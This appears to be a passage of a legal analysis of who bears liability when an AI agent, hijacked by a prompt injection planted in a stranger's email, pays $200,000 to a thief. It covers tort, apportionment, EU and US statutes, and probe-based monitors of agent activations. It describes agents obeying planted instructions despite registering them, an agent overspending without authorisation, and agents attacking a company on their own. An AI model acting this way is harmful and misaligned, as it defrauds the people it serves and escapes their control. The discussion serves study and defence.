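Computer-fraud law is less certain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some prompt injection qualifies, because it gets past restrictions in the code much as a malicious database command does. Kilovaty was writing mainly about users who manipulate a chatbot into producing forbidden content. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, thinks that indirect injection may fall outside the Act, since the attacker never enters the system. The stranger only writes an email, and the agent has permission to read it and edit the records.

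Section 2(b) may close part of that gap, because the stranger would have committed a crime if he had edited the firm's records himself. Another provision of the Act covers intentionally damaging a computer by sending a command or information, and the Act defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data. Putting a false bank account in a supplier's record seems to fit that definition. Courts are only beginning to decide who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. The law firm Shumaker identifies this as the critical question in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over an AI shopping assistant. The Ninth Circuit vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won in that case. A prosecutor would probably rely on wire fraud to charge the stranger instead.

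### Proving that a precaution would have worked

A criminal conviction will not repay the client if nobody can find the stranger. To recover from either company in tort, the client must first prove that the loss would not have happened but for that company's carelessness. The client can prove this against both companies if care by either one would have prevented the loss.

The firm argues that a phone call to the number on file would have reached the real supplier, who would have said that its bank details had not changed.

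For the developer, the answer depends on which safeguard the client says was missing. Dong and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B allow a rough calculation. The probe-triggered warning cut the success rate of attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%. If the warning never helps an attack that would otherwise have failed, the share of successful attacks that it would have stopped is

1 − 2.9/47.2 ≈ 94%.

The same calculation gives 61% for a reminder attached to every tool result and 18% for a warning in the agent's standing instructions. The client has to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the theft. On these figures, the client could do that for the first two safeguards but not for the warning, even if a jury thought it careless to omit it. The percentages for a real invoice email could be quite different.

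An expert can run the proposed probe on the activations recorded on the day of the theft. If the score is below the threshold, the warning would not have appeared, and the client's claim about that safeguard fails. If the score is above it, the expert can rerun the agent many times with the warning inserted and count how often it still pays.

### Whether the theft breaks the chain

The developer next argues that the theft was a superseding cause. Under a standard California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a superseding cause relieves a careless party of liability even if its carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Someone else's crime can be a superseding cause, but usually not when the careless party should have guarded against that crime. For example, a security company that forgets to lock a warehouse cannot blame the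 burglar for the whole loss.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts reaches this result in two steps. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. Section 34 then limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Letting an unverified email redirect a payment is careless mainly because a thief might send one, so the theft results from the risk that made the conduct careless. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts a lower court's similar statement that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the foreseeable risks.

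A torts textbook on Open Casebook treats the newer Restatement as reaching much the same conclusions as the older one, which had an explicit rule about superseding causes. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, disagree. They argue that the newer Restatement turns "negligent enabling" into ordinary negligence, although courts often refuse to hold people liable merely for making someone else's wrong easier. One of their examples is *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), in which the owner of buildings damaged by a terrorist bomb sued a fertiliser manufacturer and lost. When courts do hold a more distant party liable, Goldberg and Zipursky think that it is usually for one of three reasons:

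- the law can treat the two wrongdoers as acting together;
- the distant party's conduct was dangerous even without the second wrong;
- the distant party had a specific duty to protect the victim.

The firm is liable on their account too, because it had agreed to look after the client's money. The developer's position is harder to judge, because the developer made no promise to the client and was not working with the stranger. A model that obeys stray instructions can do some damage without a thief, for example by deleting files because of a colleague's badly worded note, but it would not have sent the $200,000 without one.

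The developer is still in a weaker position than the fertiliser company, because an agent that takes orders from a stranger has failed at something its developer trained it to do, whereas fertiliser that a terrorist turns into a bomb has not failed as fertiliser. But a court that accepts Goldberg and Zipursky's view could find for the developer, particularly since the client has lost only money and sections 19 and 34 come from a Restatement volume about physical and emotional harm.

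### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

The developer could also use the internal evidence to argue that the agent saw the fraud and chose to pay. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a car that stalls on a railway line because of a manufacturing defect. A train driver with plenty of time to stop runs it down out of malice. Under the Restatement, the manufacturer is not liable for the death, because nobody would have foreseen the driver's act. The developer would like the agent's choice to be treated like the train driver's, so that the developer is not liable either.

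But unlike the train driver, who is an independent person, the agent is the developer's own product. Section 34 is about forces of nature and the independent acts of others. An agent's output is neither, just as the failure of a car's brakes is not an independent act that excuses the company that made them. Some legislatures have also restricted defences based on an AI system's autonomy. The more convincingly the recording shows that the agent recognised the fraud and paid anyway, the more it looks like evidence of a fault in the model.

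The firm's conduct gives the developer a better argument. Mukherjee and Chang would generally excuse a developer whose customer deliberately defeats strong safeguards, because that is hard to foresee, but they say a manufacturer must still design for foreseeable misuse. In one case they cite, a tyre company was liable for a crash at a speed above its tyres' rating because it could have foreseen that someone would fit them to a sports car. The developer may therefore escape liability if the firm hacked the model to remove a required confirmation. But if the firm ticked a box that allowed unattended payments, the developer could easily have foreseen it, and the choice should affect the firm's share of the loss rather than end the client's claim.

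### How a jury sets the shares

Most American states now ask the jury to divide responsibility in percentages. Under section 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability, published in 2000, the jury considers how each party's conduct created the risk, including whether the party was aware of the risk or indifferent to it and whether it intended the harm. The jury also considers how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. (This Restatement covers injuries and damage to property, so a court would be borrowing its rules for a purely financial loss, and state statutes often differ from it.)

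Awareness therefore matters in a civil case even when nobody has to prove knowledge. A developer that knew from its tests that its model followed planted instructions should bear a larger share than one that had no way of knowing. But section 8 is about the awareness of the parties sharing the loss, and the agent is not one of them. If jurors think the agent deserves 20% of the blame, they have to assign that 20% to people or companies.

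Kolt's criteria, the ability to prevent harm and the means to repair it, mostly favour giving the developer a larger share of the loss, since it has the safety test results and can change the model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that the economic principle of placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply often points to the AI provider, because users may be unable to find or fix a defect. In the bookkeeping case it could point to the firm instead, since about $670 a year of phone calls would have been enough to avoid the loss. Gabison and Xian also observe that a business can be negligent in selecting or supervising an agent, and the firm could have been negligent in either way.

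Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would leave activations out of the exercise altogether. Yao considers interpretability too immature to serve as evidence in tort cases and would rely on the log of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. A court would find the harmful step in the log and ask:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
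3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation?

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to a *New York Times* report, the agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would treat the sponsorship as an unauthorised way of pursuing the man's own goal. Whoever let the agent commit money without a spending cap or a confirmation step might then be liable, and the man would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments.

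The bookkeeping payment fits the same category. The firm wanted the agent to update records and pay invoices. Changing the bank details was a step towards that, and the agent had permission to do it. The main fault is then the missing confirmation check, which either company could have added.

Yao's approach has the advantage of using records that a jury can read, but it has an odd consequence for planted instructions. If the stranger had asked for something unrelated to bookkeeping, such as a copy of the client list, the log would show no connection to the firm's goal. Yao would then compare the agent to an employee who has abandoned his job to pursue his own ends, clear the user of liability for the agent's conduct, and hold the developer strictly liable. Each company's share of the loss would depend partly on how well the stranger imitated ordinary work, even though neither company had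 acted differently.

### Dividing the $200,000

Suppose, for illustration, that a jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to the stranger, 25% to the developer and 15% to the firm. If the stranger can't be found, the rules for a missing wrongdoer matter a great deal, because they determine who bears that 60%.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The developer pays $50,000 and the firm $30,000, so the client recovers $80,000 and loses the stranger's $120,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $200,000 from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Some states use several liability but reallocate a share that nobody can collect. If d and f are the developer's and the firm's shares and L is the loss, a proportional reallocation makes the developer pay

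L × d / (d + f) = $200,000 × 25/40 = $125,000,

and the firm pays the remaining $75,000. The result should be similar in a state that does not compare deliberate wrongs with careless ones. There, the jury would divide the whole loss between the two companies.

Under section 14 of the Apportionment Restatement, a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If only the firm fits that description, it owes 75% of the loss, or $150,000, and the developer owes $50,000. If both companies fit it, the client can collect the stranger's $120,000 share from either.

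The client's answer to the superseding-cause defence also helps here. The client argues that theft was the very risk the company should have guarded against, which is close to what section 14 requires. The rule exists because the thief's guilt will usually far exceed the guard's carelessness. Without it, a company hired to prevent thefts would pay a smaller share of the loss the worse the thief's conduct was.

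Now suppose that internal evidence persuades the jury to move five percentage points from the firm to the developer.

| Rule | Client recovers | Developer pays at 25% | Firm pays at 15% | Developer pays at 30% | Firm pays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Stranger's share reallocated in proportion | $200,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
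| Section 14 applied to the firm alone | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |

The move is worth $25,000 under proportional reallocation and $10,000 under the other two rules. It doesn't change what the client recovers, as long as both companies can pay. The firm therefore has more reason than the client to pay for an expert on activations, though the expert could easily cost more than $25,000.

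Under several liability, the client would do better to argue about the stranger's share. Moving five percentage points from the stranger to either company would give the client another $10,000. The choice of rule matters much more, since it determines who bears the missing $120,000.

### What would justify moving the five points

The recording alone should not change the jury's percentages. It shows that the agent registered something and paid anyway, but the jury has already assigned the developer 25% for supplying an agent that could be hijacked. Adding five points because the agent "knew" would count the same failure twice.

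The firm's lawyer needs evidence of what the developer's staff knew or did. For example, the staff may have seen this model register planted instructions in tests and obey them, and had a working warning that they did not release. They may have run a probe for larger customers but not for small ones, or told the firm that the model was safe for unattended payments when their own results suggested otherwise. Any of these would be evidence of awareness or indifference under section 8. The recording would then connect the developer's general knowledge to this payment by showing that the signal was present and that the warning would have appeared.

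Internal evidence could also shift more of the loss to the firm. The probe might detect nothing in the stranger's email. That would weaken the claim that the developer should have used the probe, and the phone call would remain the obvious precaution. Or the activations might correctly represent the email as a message from outside, and the agent might have acted on it because the firm had told it to accept changes from suppliers' emails. An expert could test this by rerunning the agent with the developer's default instructions in place of the firm's. If the agent then usually stops to ask for confirmation, the firm's instructions probably caused it to act without asking.

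The firm would be in a worse position if the agent had reported its suspicion. If the agent wrote "unverified change of bank details" in a daily summary that nobody read, the firm still had a warning in plain English. The developer could argue that the model had detected the problem and reported it to the people who could stop the payment.

Missing records could also change the division of loss. Yao would let a court draw an adverse inference against whichever party controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to that party. If the developer kept no usable record of the agent's tool calls, it might lose the five points even if no expert read the agent's activations.

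### Contribution and contracts

The jury's percentages may not determine who finally pays. Suppose the client collects all $200,000 from the firm under joint and several liability. The firm can normally claim contribution from the developer for whatever it paid beyond its own share, which is $125,000 if the two companies split the stranger's share in proportion. But contribution generally requires both companies to have been liable to the client. If a court decides that the developer had no duty to protect the client from a purely financial loss, the firm has no right to contribution and must rely on its contract with the developer.

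Gabison and Xian argue that providers and users should use contracts to divide these risks, because a provider cannot predict everything that its customers will do with an agent. They add that courts and legislatures must first clarify who is liable without a contract, so that the parties know what they are bargaining over. A small bookkeeping firm has little bargaining power, though, and will probably accept the developer's standard terms.

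Two kinds of term in the firm's contract with the developer could undo the jury's division. The first is a cap on the developer's liability, often set at what the customer paid in the previous year. If the firm pays $6,000 a year and the cap covers contribution claims, the firm recovers $6,000 instead of $125,000 and bears the other $194,000 of the $200,000 loss. The cap does not bind the client, who never agreed to it. The second is an indemnity, a promise by the firm to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the firm's use of the model. If the client collects $125,000 from the developer and $75,000 from the firm, an enforceable indemnity would leave the firm paying the full $200,000.

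Courts read such terms narrowly when a company uses them to avoid liability for its own negligence, and many will not enforce them for a company that was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. A five-point shift would therefore help the firm much less than proof that the developer's staff had watched the model recognise planted instructions and obey them, and had still sold it for unattended payments. If that proof defeated the cap, the firm could recover $125,000 from the developer instead of $6,000.

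## What current statutes and bills would make of the evidence

Legislatures can change the outcome of the bookkeeping case without settling what an agent knows, by making a developer liable regardless of fault, abolishing a defence or creating a new crime. The value of a recording of the agent's activations then depends on whether the law makes knowledge relevant to liability, and on whose knowledge counts. So far, legislators have mostly been concerned with what people and companies knew, rather than what the model knew.

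### The European product liability directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 EU law that made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they had been careful. Member states must write the new directive into national law. The new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the old law still covers earlier ones, so the release date of a model version could determine which law applies.

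American courts are still deciding whether a model is a product, but the EU's Product Liability Directive counts AI systems as products, along with stand-alone software and software as a service (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

The bookkeeping client could not use these rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, they cover damage to natural persons, not companies. An individual client could not use them either, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss. The client would have to rely on national law, which varies by country. German law, for example, rarely compensates purely financial loss caused by carelessness outside a contract. Section 826 of its Civil Code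 does allow a claim against someone who caused the loss deliberately and immorally, so the developer's knowledge would matter there. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to establish such intent by adding up what a company's different employees knew, much as the D.C. Circuit had refused in 2010.

Suppose instead that a woman in Lyon uses an agent built on the same developer's model to sort her private email. A stranger sends a message telling the agent to delete her files, and the agent wipes her family photographs. A specialist recovers them for €5,000. Her claim does fall under the directive. The legal publisher Chambers notes that claimants must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or knew anything.

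Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer's defence that everybody knows agents sometimes obey planted instructions would be weak, because the test is what people are entitled to expect rather than what they do expect. The directive's preamble also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

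A probe reading would do little to prove the defect, because an agent that deletes the photographs is no more dangerous if it registered the planted instruction than if it didn't. The reading might still help show that the developer could have used the signal to trigger a warning. Unlike plaintiffs in many American states, the plaintiff here doesn't have to prove a reasonable alternative design, but a court may expect more safety from a product if its maker left out a cheap improvement.

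### Who has to explain the model

Internal evidence matters more under the directive's rules on proof. Once the woman has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the order is necessary and proportionate and protects trade secrets. The preamble extends this to documents the developer has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. If the developer ran an injection monitor, she could ask for the monitor's record of the stranger's message.

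It is less clear whether she could demand activations that nobody saved. She could argue that the developer has the transcript and the weights, and that recomputing the activations from them only compiles existing evidence. The developer could reply that recomputing them is a new experiment. This matters because a court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose.

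The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. It may also be an obvious malfunction when an agent deletes its owner's photographs on a stranger's orders, though the developer would say the agent was following instructions in its input.

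A further presumption helps claimants with complex technology. If the woman still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, but shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link. One of the preamble's examples is a claimant who could prove causation only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. In the American version of the bookkeeping case, the client would probably have to pay for an expert on activations. Under this rule, the developer may need the expert, because it has to rebut the presumption. An ordinary rerun without the stranger's message might serve the developer better. If the agent still deletes the photographs, perhaps because the woman had told it to clear out large files, the message wasn't the cause.

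### What the developer could have discovered

The directive does have one defence that depends on knowledge. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so what a developer's engineers actually knew doesn't matter, and the developer gains nothing by not reading the research.

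The developer might argue that nobody knew until 2026 that a model could encode exposure to an attack and obey anyway. But the defect is that the agent obeys strangers, which researchers discovered years earlier without looking at activations. Showing that nobody can prevent every attack would not be enough either. In a 1995 case about an exploding mineral water bottle, the German Federal Court of Justice rejected the same defence under the old directive because manufacturers knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, even if no inspection could find them all.

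For a hosted model, the relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the product. The developer therefore cannot rely on what researchers knew at launch if they learned more before the photographs disappeared.

The directive also resolves most of the argument about the stranger. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The developer would owe the woman the full €5,000 and could try to recover it from the stranger. A court can reduce her compensation only for her own fault or that of someone she is responsible for. In the American calculations, a jury might assign the stranger 60% of the responsibility, and the client might lose that share of the compensation.

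### The presumption that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people and companies that had to prove fault under national law. The court would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if the claimant showed three things:

1. the defendant had broken a legal duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of damage;
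2. it was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the output;
3. the output had led to the damage.

For most systems outside the EU's "high-risk" category, the court would have applied the presumption only if it thought causation excessively difficult to prove. The bookkeeping client would hardly need the presumption against the firm, since the client could easily explain how a phone call to the supplier would have stopped the payment. The presumption would be more useful against the developer, if the client could identify a suitable duty the developer had broken.

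Suppose the developer had a duty to add a probe-triggered warning. The client would not have to prove that the warning would have prevented the payment. The developer could rebut this presumption of causation with internal evidence that the probe's score for that email was too low to trigger the warning. The proposal did not presume that the agent, or anyone at the developer, knew about the attack.

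The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, thought a fault-based law would leave victims of general-purpose AI systems without effective access to evidence, and wanted strict liability instead. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The gap remains for purely financial losses like the client's.

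### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The statute creates no new claim and does not change the mental state that existing claims require.

Under AB 316, the developer in the bookkeeping case could not escape liability by arguing that the agent recognised the fraud and decided on its own to pay. The developer could still argue that the stranger or the firm was at fault, that its own conduct did not cause the loss, or that it could not have foreseen the theft.

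The developer could bring the recording back into court to argue foreseeability. It might concede that it is responsible for the agent but say that nobody could have expected a model to register an attack and then obey it. A judge would have to decide whether this was a genuine argument about foreseeability or the banned defence in different words. The argument would fail on the facts if the developer's own tests had shown the same behaviour. AB 316 restricts only defendants, so the client could still use the recording as evidence that the model was badly designed.

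Congress could displace some of these state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care might remove one of the client's main problems in suing the developer, but only if it covered financial losses and let private parties sue. AB 316's survival would depend on how the final text defined a state AI law.

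### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability law for AI systems. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, shows that the Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it only as "introduced" in August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

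The bill would greatly help the bookkeeping client because its definition of harm includes financial injury. A developer would be liable if it caused the harm by designing the system carelessly, if it carelessly failed to give adequate warnings, or if the system did not meet an express promise. It would also be strictly liable for a system in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

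Only the claim about warnings refers directly to knowledge. The client would have to prove that, when the product left the developer's control, the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it given the science of the time. The developer's general knowledge of prompt injection would probably be enough, so the agent's reading of one email would add nothing. But a developer isn't liable for failing to warn of an "open and obvious" risk, and it could argue that any business giving an agent both a public mailbox and a payment tool should have seen this one. The client could answer that an ordinary bookkeeper expects mistakes like a spam filter's, but not a payment made on a stranger's orders.

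For design claims, the client would usually have to show a reasonable alternative design, as under the common law. The bill defines design as the system's "intended or known" characteristics, but adds that these include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer who hadn't noticed a knowledge–action gap in its model could try to rely on the first phrase, and the client on the second. Repeated tests would help the client by showing that the behaviour was a stable feature of the model and not an accident in one run.

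The client might not need to identify the specific defect. A court could infer one if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of something else. The developer would argue that the stranger who sent the email caused the incident. The client would reply that the stranger was not the sole cause, because the email could have no effect unless the agent obeyed it.

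Under the bill, a deployer would be liable in the developer's place only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if nobody could make the developer pay. Omitting a phone call is neither modification nor intentional misuse. If the developer was solvent and before the court, the judge would have to dismiss the firm from the federal case on request, even though the firm could have prevented the loss for about $670 a year. The client could still sue the firm under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

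Intentional misuse depends on the firm's mental state. If the developer had prohibited unattended payments, a message showing that the firm's manager had decided to ignore this rule would be strong evidence of misuse. The agent's activations would not show what the manager intended.

The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability to its customers. That could defeat the $6,000 cap that left the bookkeeping firm with nearly all of the loss. But the client might not be able to sue, because the section on who may sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, even though the bill defines "claimant" as any person, including a company.

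### "Unintended" actions in the SAFE AI Act draft

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for companies that build the most advanced models. The sponsors released draft text for discussion on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties".

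That phrase is the journalists' summary, but any such provision has to settle whose intentions determine whether an action is unintended. In the bookkeeping case, there are at least four candidates.

If the developer's intentions count, the payment was unintended, because nobody there wanted its model to pay a thief. The same is true if the firm's intentions count, although the firm did intend the agent to pay whatever account was on the supplier's record. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have noted that the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Here, the firm intended to pay the account on file but not to pay a thief. A court that used the first description would leave out most cases in which an attacker corrupts an ordinary task, so the second makes more sense.

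The stranger intended the payment. If "unintended" meant that no human intended the action, the developer would be liable when its agents attacked a company on their own, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but not when a criminal hijacked them. A developer could defend that distinction by arguing that the law was aimed at models that go rogue. But this reading would give developers no reason to protect third parties from prompt injection.

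Judging "unintended" by the model's own intentions would produce the strangest result. If the agent registered that the email was untrusted and paid anyway, the developer could say that the model had intended to pay, so the action was not "unintended". Stronger evidence that the model recognised the fraud would strengthen this defence. An exposure signal could not establish the defence, because it indicates only that the agent had just read an injection, not that it had a plan. Words of suspicion found in the model by a tool like the Jacobian lens would come closer to establishing it, but would still not show that the agent meant to pay a thief.

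Congress could avoid this by defining an unintended action as one outside what the developer designed the model to do and the deployer authorised, whatever the attacker intended or the model represented. A court would then compare the payment with the firm's instructions. Internal evidence would not bear on whether the action was unintended, though it might still help show how the payment happened.

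The words "against third parties" could also cause trouble. Hugging Face was plainly a third party, with no connection to the tests. The bookkeeping client has no relationship with the developer, but it hired the firm that ran the agent, and the developer might argue that the agent was acting for the client, not against it. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

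### Criminal liability and shields from liability

On 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. The bookkeeping firm could count as a user.

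A criminal statute would have to deal with mental states more carefully than the civil bills do. If Congress required knowledge, a prosecutor would have to prove that a person knew, and the agent's activations would not prove that. If Congress did not specify a mental state, federal courts would usually assume that the accused had to know the facts that made the conduct criminal. Recklessness would be easier to prove, for example against an executive who had seen a model obey planted instructions in tests and then approved it to make payments unattended.

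Congress could also drop the requirement to prove knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to do so. His fine was $50 on each of five counts. Congress could copy that model for AI, but courts accept it more readily when penalties are light.

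Some bills use knowledge in the opposite way, to decide when a developer loses protection. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, provided they had published the required safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would require those reports to cover how a developer assesses whether its safeguards work. Results showing that a model's warning signals did not stop it from obeying attackers could appear in the report, and could also be evidence of recklessness if the developer ignored them.

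The federal RISE Act would offer a similar shield for AI that professionals use. According to VentureBeat, developers would have to publish known failure modes, update their documents within 30 days of finding a new flaw, and avoid reckless conduct. A developer that found a knowledge–action gap in its model would have to disclose it or risk losing the shield. The professional's own duties would not change, so a bookkeeping firm, if it counted as a professional, would still have to check its payments.

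Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make what an AI agent knew irrelevant or nearly so. One, written for state legislatures, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm without requiring proof of negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. The other would treat advanced models as products, and whether a model was defective would depend partly on whether its control mechanisms and testing were adequate. Under that bill, an expert could use internal evidence to show that a working control was missing.

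### Law reform in the US, Britain and the UN

Law-reform bodies have studied some of the same questions. In 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The project's principles will not bind judges, but judges often follow the institute's work. In England and Wales, the Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law* considered how an autonomous system might cause harm for which nobody is liable, and noted that rules that depend on a mental state are difficult to apply. It discussed, but did not recommend, giving some AI systems legal personality.

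In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a draft statement for consultation that starts from existing law. Since an AI system cannot be liable, a claimant has to find a person or company that is. On this approach, a claimant who proved what an agent registered would still need a rule connecting that evidence to the person or company.

The United Nations' trade law commission has written such a rule for contracts, though it concerns human expectations. Under its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a person generally can't rely on an automated system's action if they knew, or should have known, that the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it. If the bookkeeping agent had accepted an absurd contract from the stranger, a court would ask what the firm could reasonably have expected and what the stranger knew or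 should have known, but would not have to ask what the agent knew.

The table summarises the main instruments as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who could be liable | Mental element | Use of internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Adopted; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer, including a model developer | None, but a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect | Disclosure; proving or rebutting defect and causation |
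| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Anyone at fault under national law | Whatever national law required | Rebutting the presumed causal link |
| California AB 316 | In force | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Can't support a defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate committee | Mainly the developer | None for strict liability; known or foreseeable risk for warnings; intent for deployer misuse | Showing a defect or a safer design |
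| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer | Depends on whose intentions make an action "unintended" | Little, unless the model's own intentions count |
| Senate push of 30 September | Proposal | Makers and users | Not settled | Could link what staff knew to a particular incident |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill | Developer | Intent or recklessness removes the shield | Test results could show that staff knew of the risk |
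| RISE Act | Bill | Developer; professionals keep their own duties | Recklessness removes the shield | Findings about the model may be failure modes it must publish |

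## What happens if internal evidence counts

Most of these laws leave courts to decide how much weight to give a recording of an agent's activations. Their decision will affect how developers monitor agents in the future, as well as who is liable for past thefts. A developer that expects a jury to see its probe readings might act on them sooner, or it might stop taking them.

### What the evidence could add

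The stranger's email proves that there was an attack, but not that the developer could have caught it before the money left. A probe can help prove that, because it reads the activations before the agent acts. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested a monitor that read the agent's internal state and steered the model when the reading looked bad. On the open model gpt-oss, the monitor fired on 16% of 4,078 actions, and steering changed the action in 73% of those cases. In a larger set of 14,674 actions, it fired on 2.8%, and steering changed 79% of those. A changed action isn't always a prevented theft, and a bookkeeper might not tolerate a system that interferes with one action in six. Still, the results suggest that internal readings can be useful before a loss as well as afterwards.

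Internal evidence can also protect a careful developer. If the developer's monitor flagged the email and held the payment while someone contacted the firm, the log of readings would show that the developer acted on the monitor's warnings. A court that refused to look at the log would have trouble telling this developer from one whose monitor did nothing.

It may also matter whether the agent missed the attack or registered it and carried on. If the agent missed it, the developer needed better detection or a control outside the model. If the agent registered it, the developer could have used that signal to trigger a warning or a pause. But these cases are hard to tell apart. *The Agent Knew* used AgentDojo's standard attack, which signs the planted instruction in the user's name, and the agents mostly took it for the user's own instruction. The internal reading of whether an action was authorised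 went up, and gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the calls that served the attacker. An expert who had only an exposure probe might tell a jury that these agents had registered the attacks and carried on, when most of them had been fooled.

### Developers may stop looking

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's customers suffer 100 thefts of $200,000 a year, and that courts make the developer pay for 10% of them. Its yearly bill is

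100 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $2 million.

The developer then builds a monitor that stops 80 of the thefts. The logs show a warning for each of the other 20, and courts that treat those warnings as knowledge make the developer pay for 60% of them:

20 × 0.60 × $200,000 = $2.4 million.

The monitor has prevented $16 million of theft, but the developer is $400,000 worse off, before counting the cost of the monitor. If a monitor stops a share r of thefts and raises the share of successful thefts that the developer pays for from q₀ to q₁, the developer loses money whenever (1 − r)q₁ > q₀. A slightly better monitor would reverse the result here, and developers also want customers to trust their agents. But a developer's lawyers will make a similar calculation, and they may advise it to delete the logs or not to build the monitor.

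One remedy is for a legislature to require companies to keep the agent's transcript, the exact model version and the output of any monitor they run. This would cost little, since a score for each turn takes up a few bytes and an expert can recompute the full activations from the transcript. But a developer with no monitor would also comply, because the law would not require anyone to take readings.

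An adverse inference from missing records would deter deletion, but current law limits it. A company usually has to preserve data only once it can anticipate a lawsuit, and that duty doesn't require it to take readings in the first place. The inference would therefore work best as the penalty for breaking a duty to log. The company should be able to rebut it, because otherwise a small firm that lost its records in a server failure would be treated as if it had hidden them.

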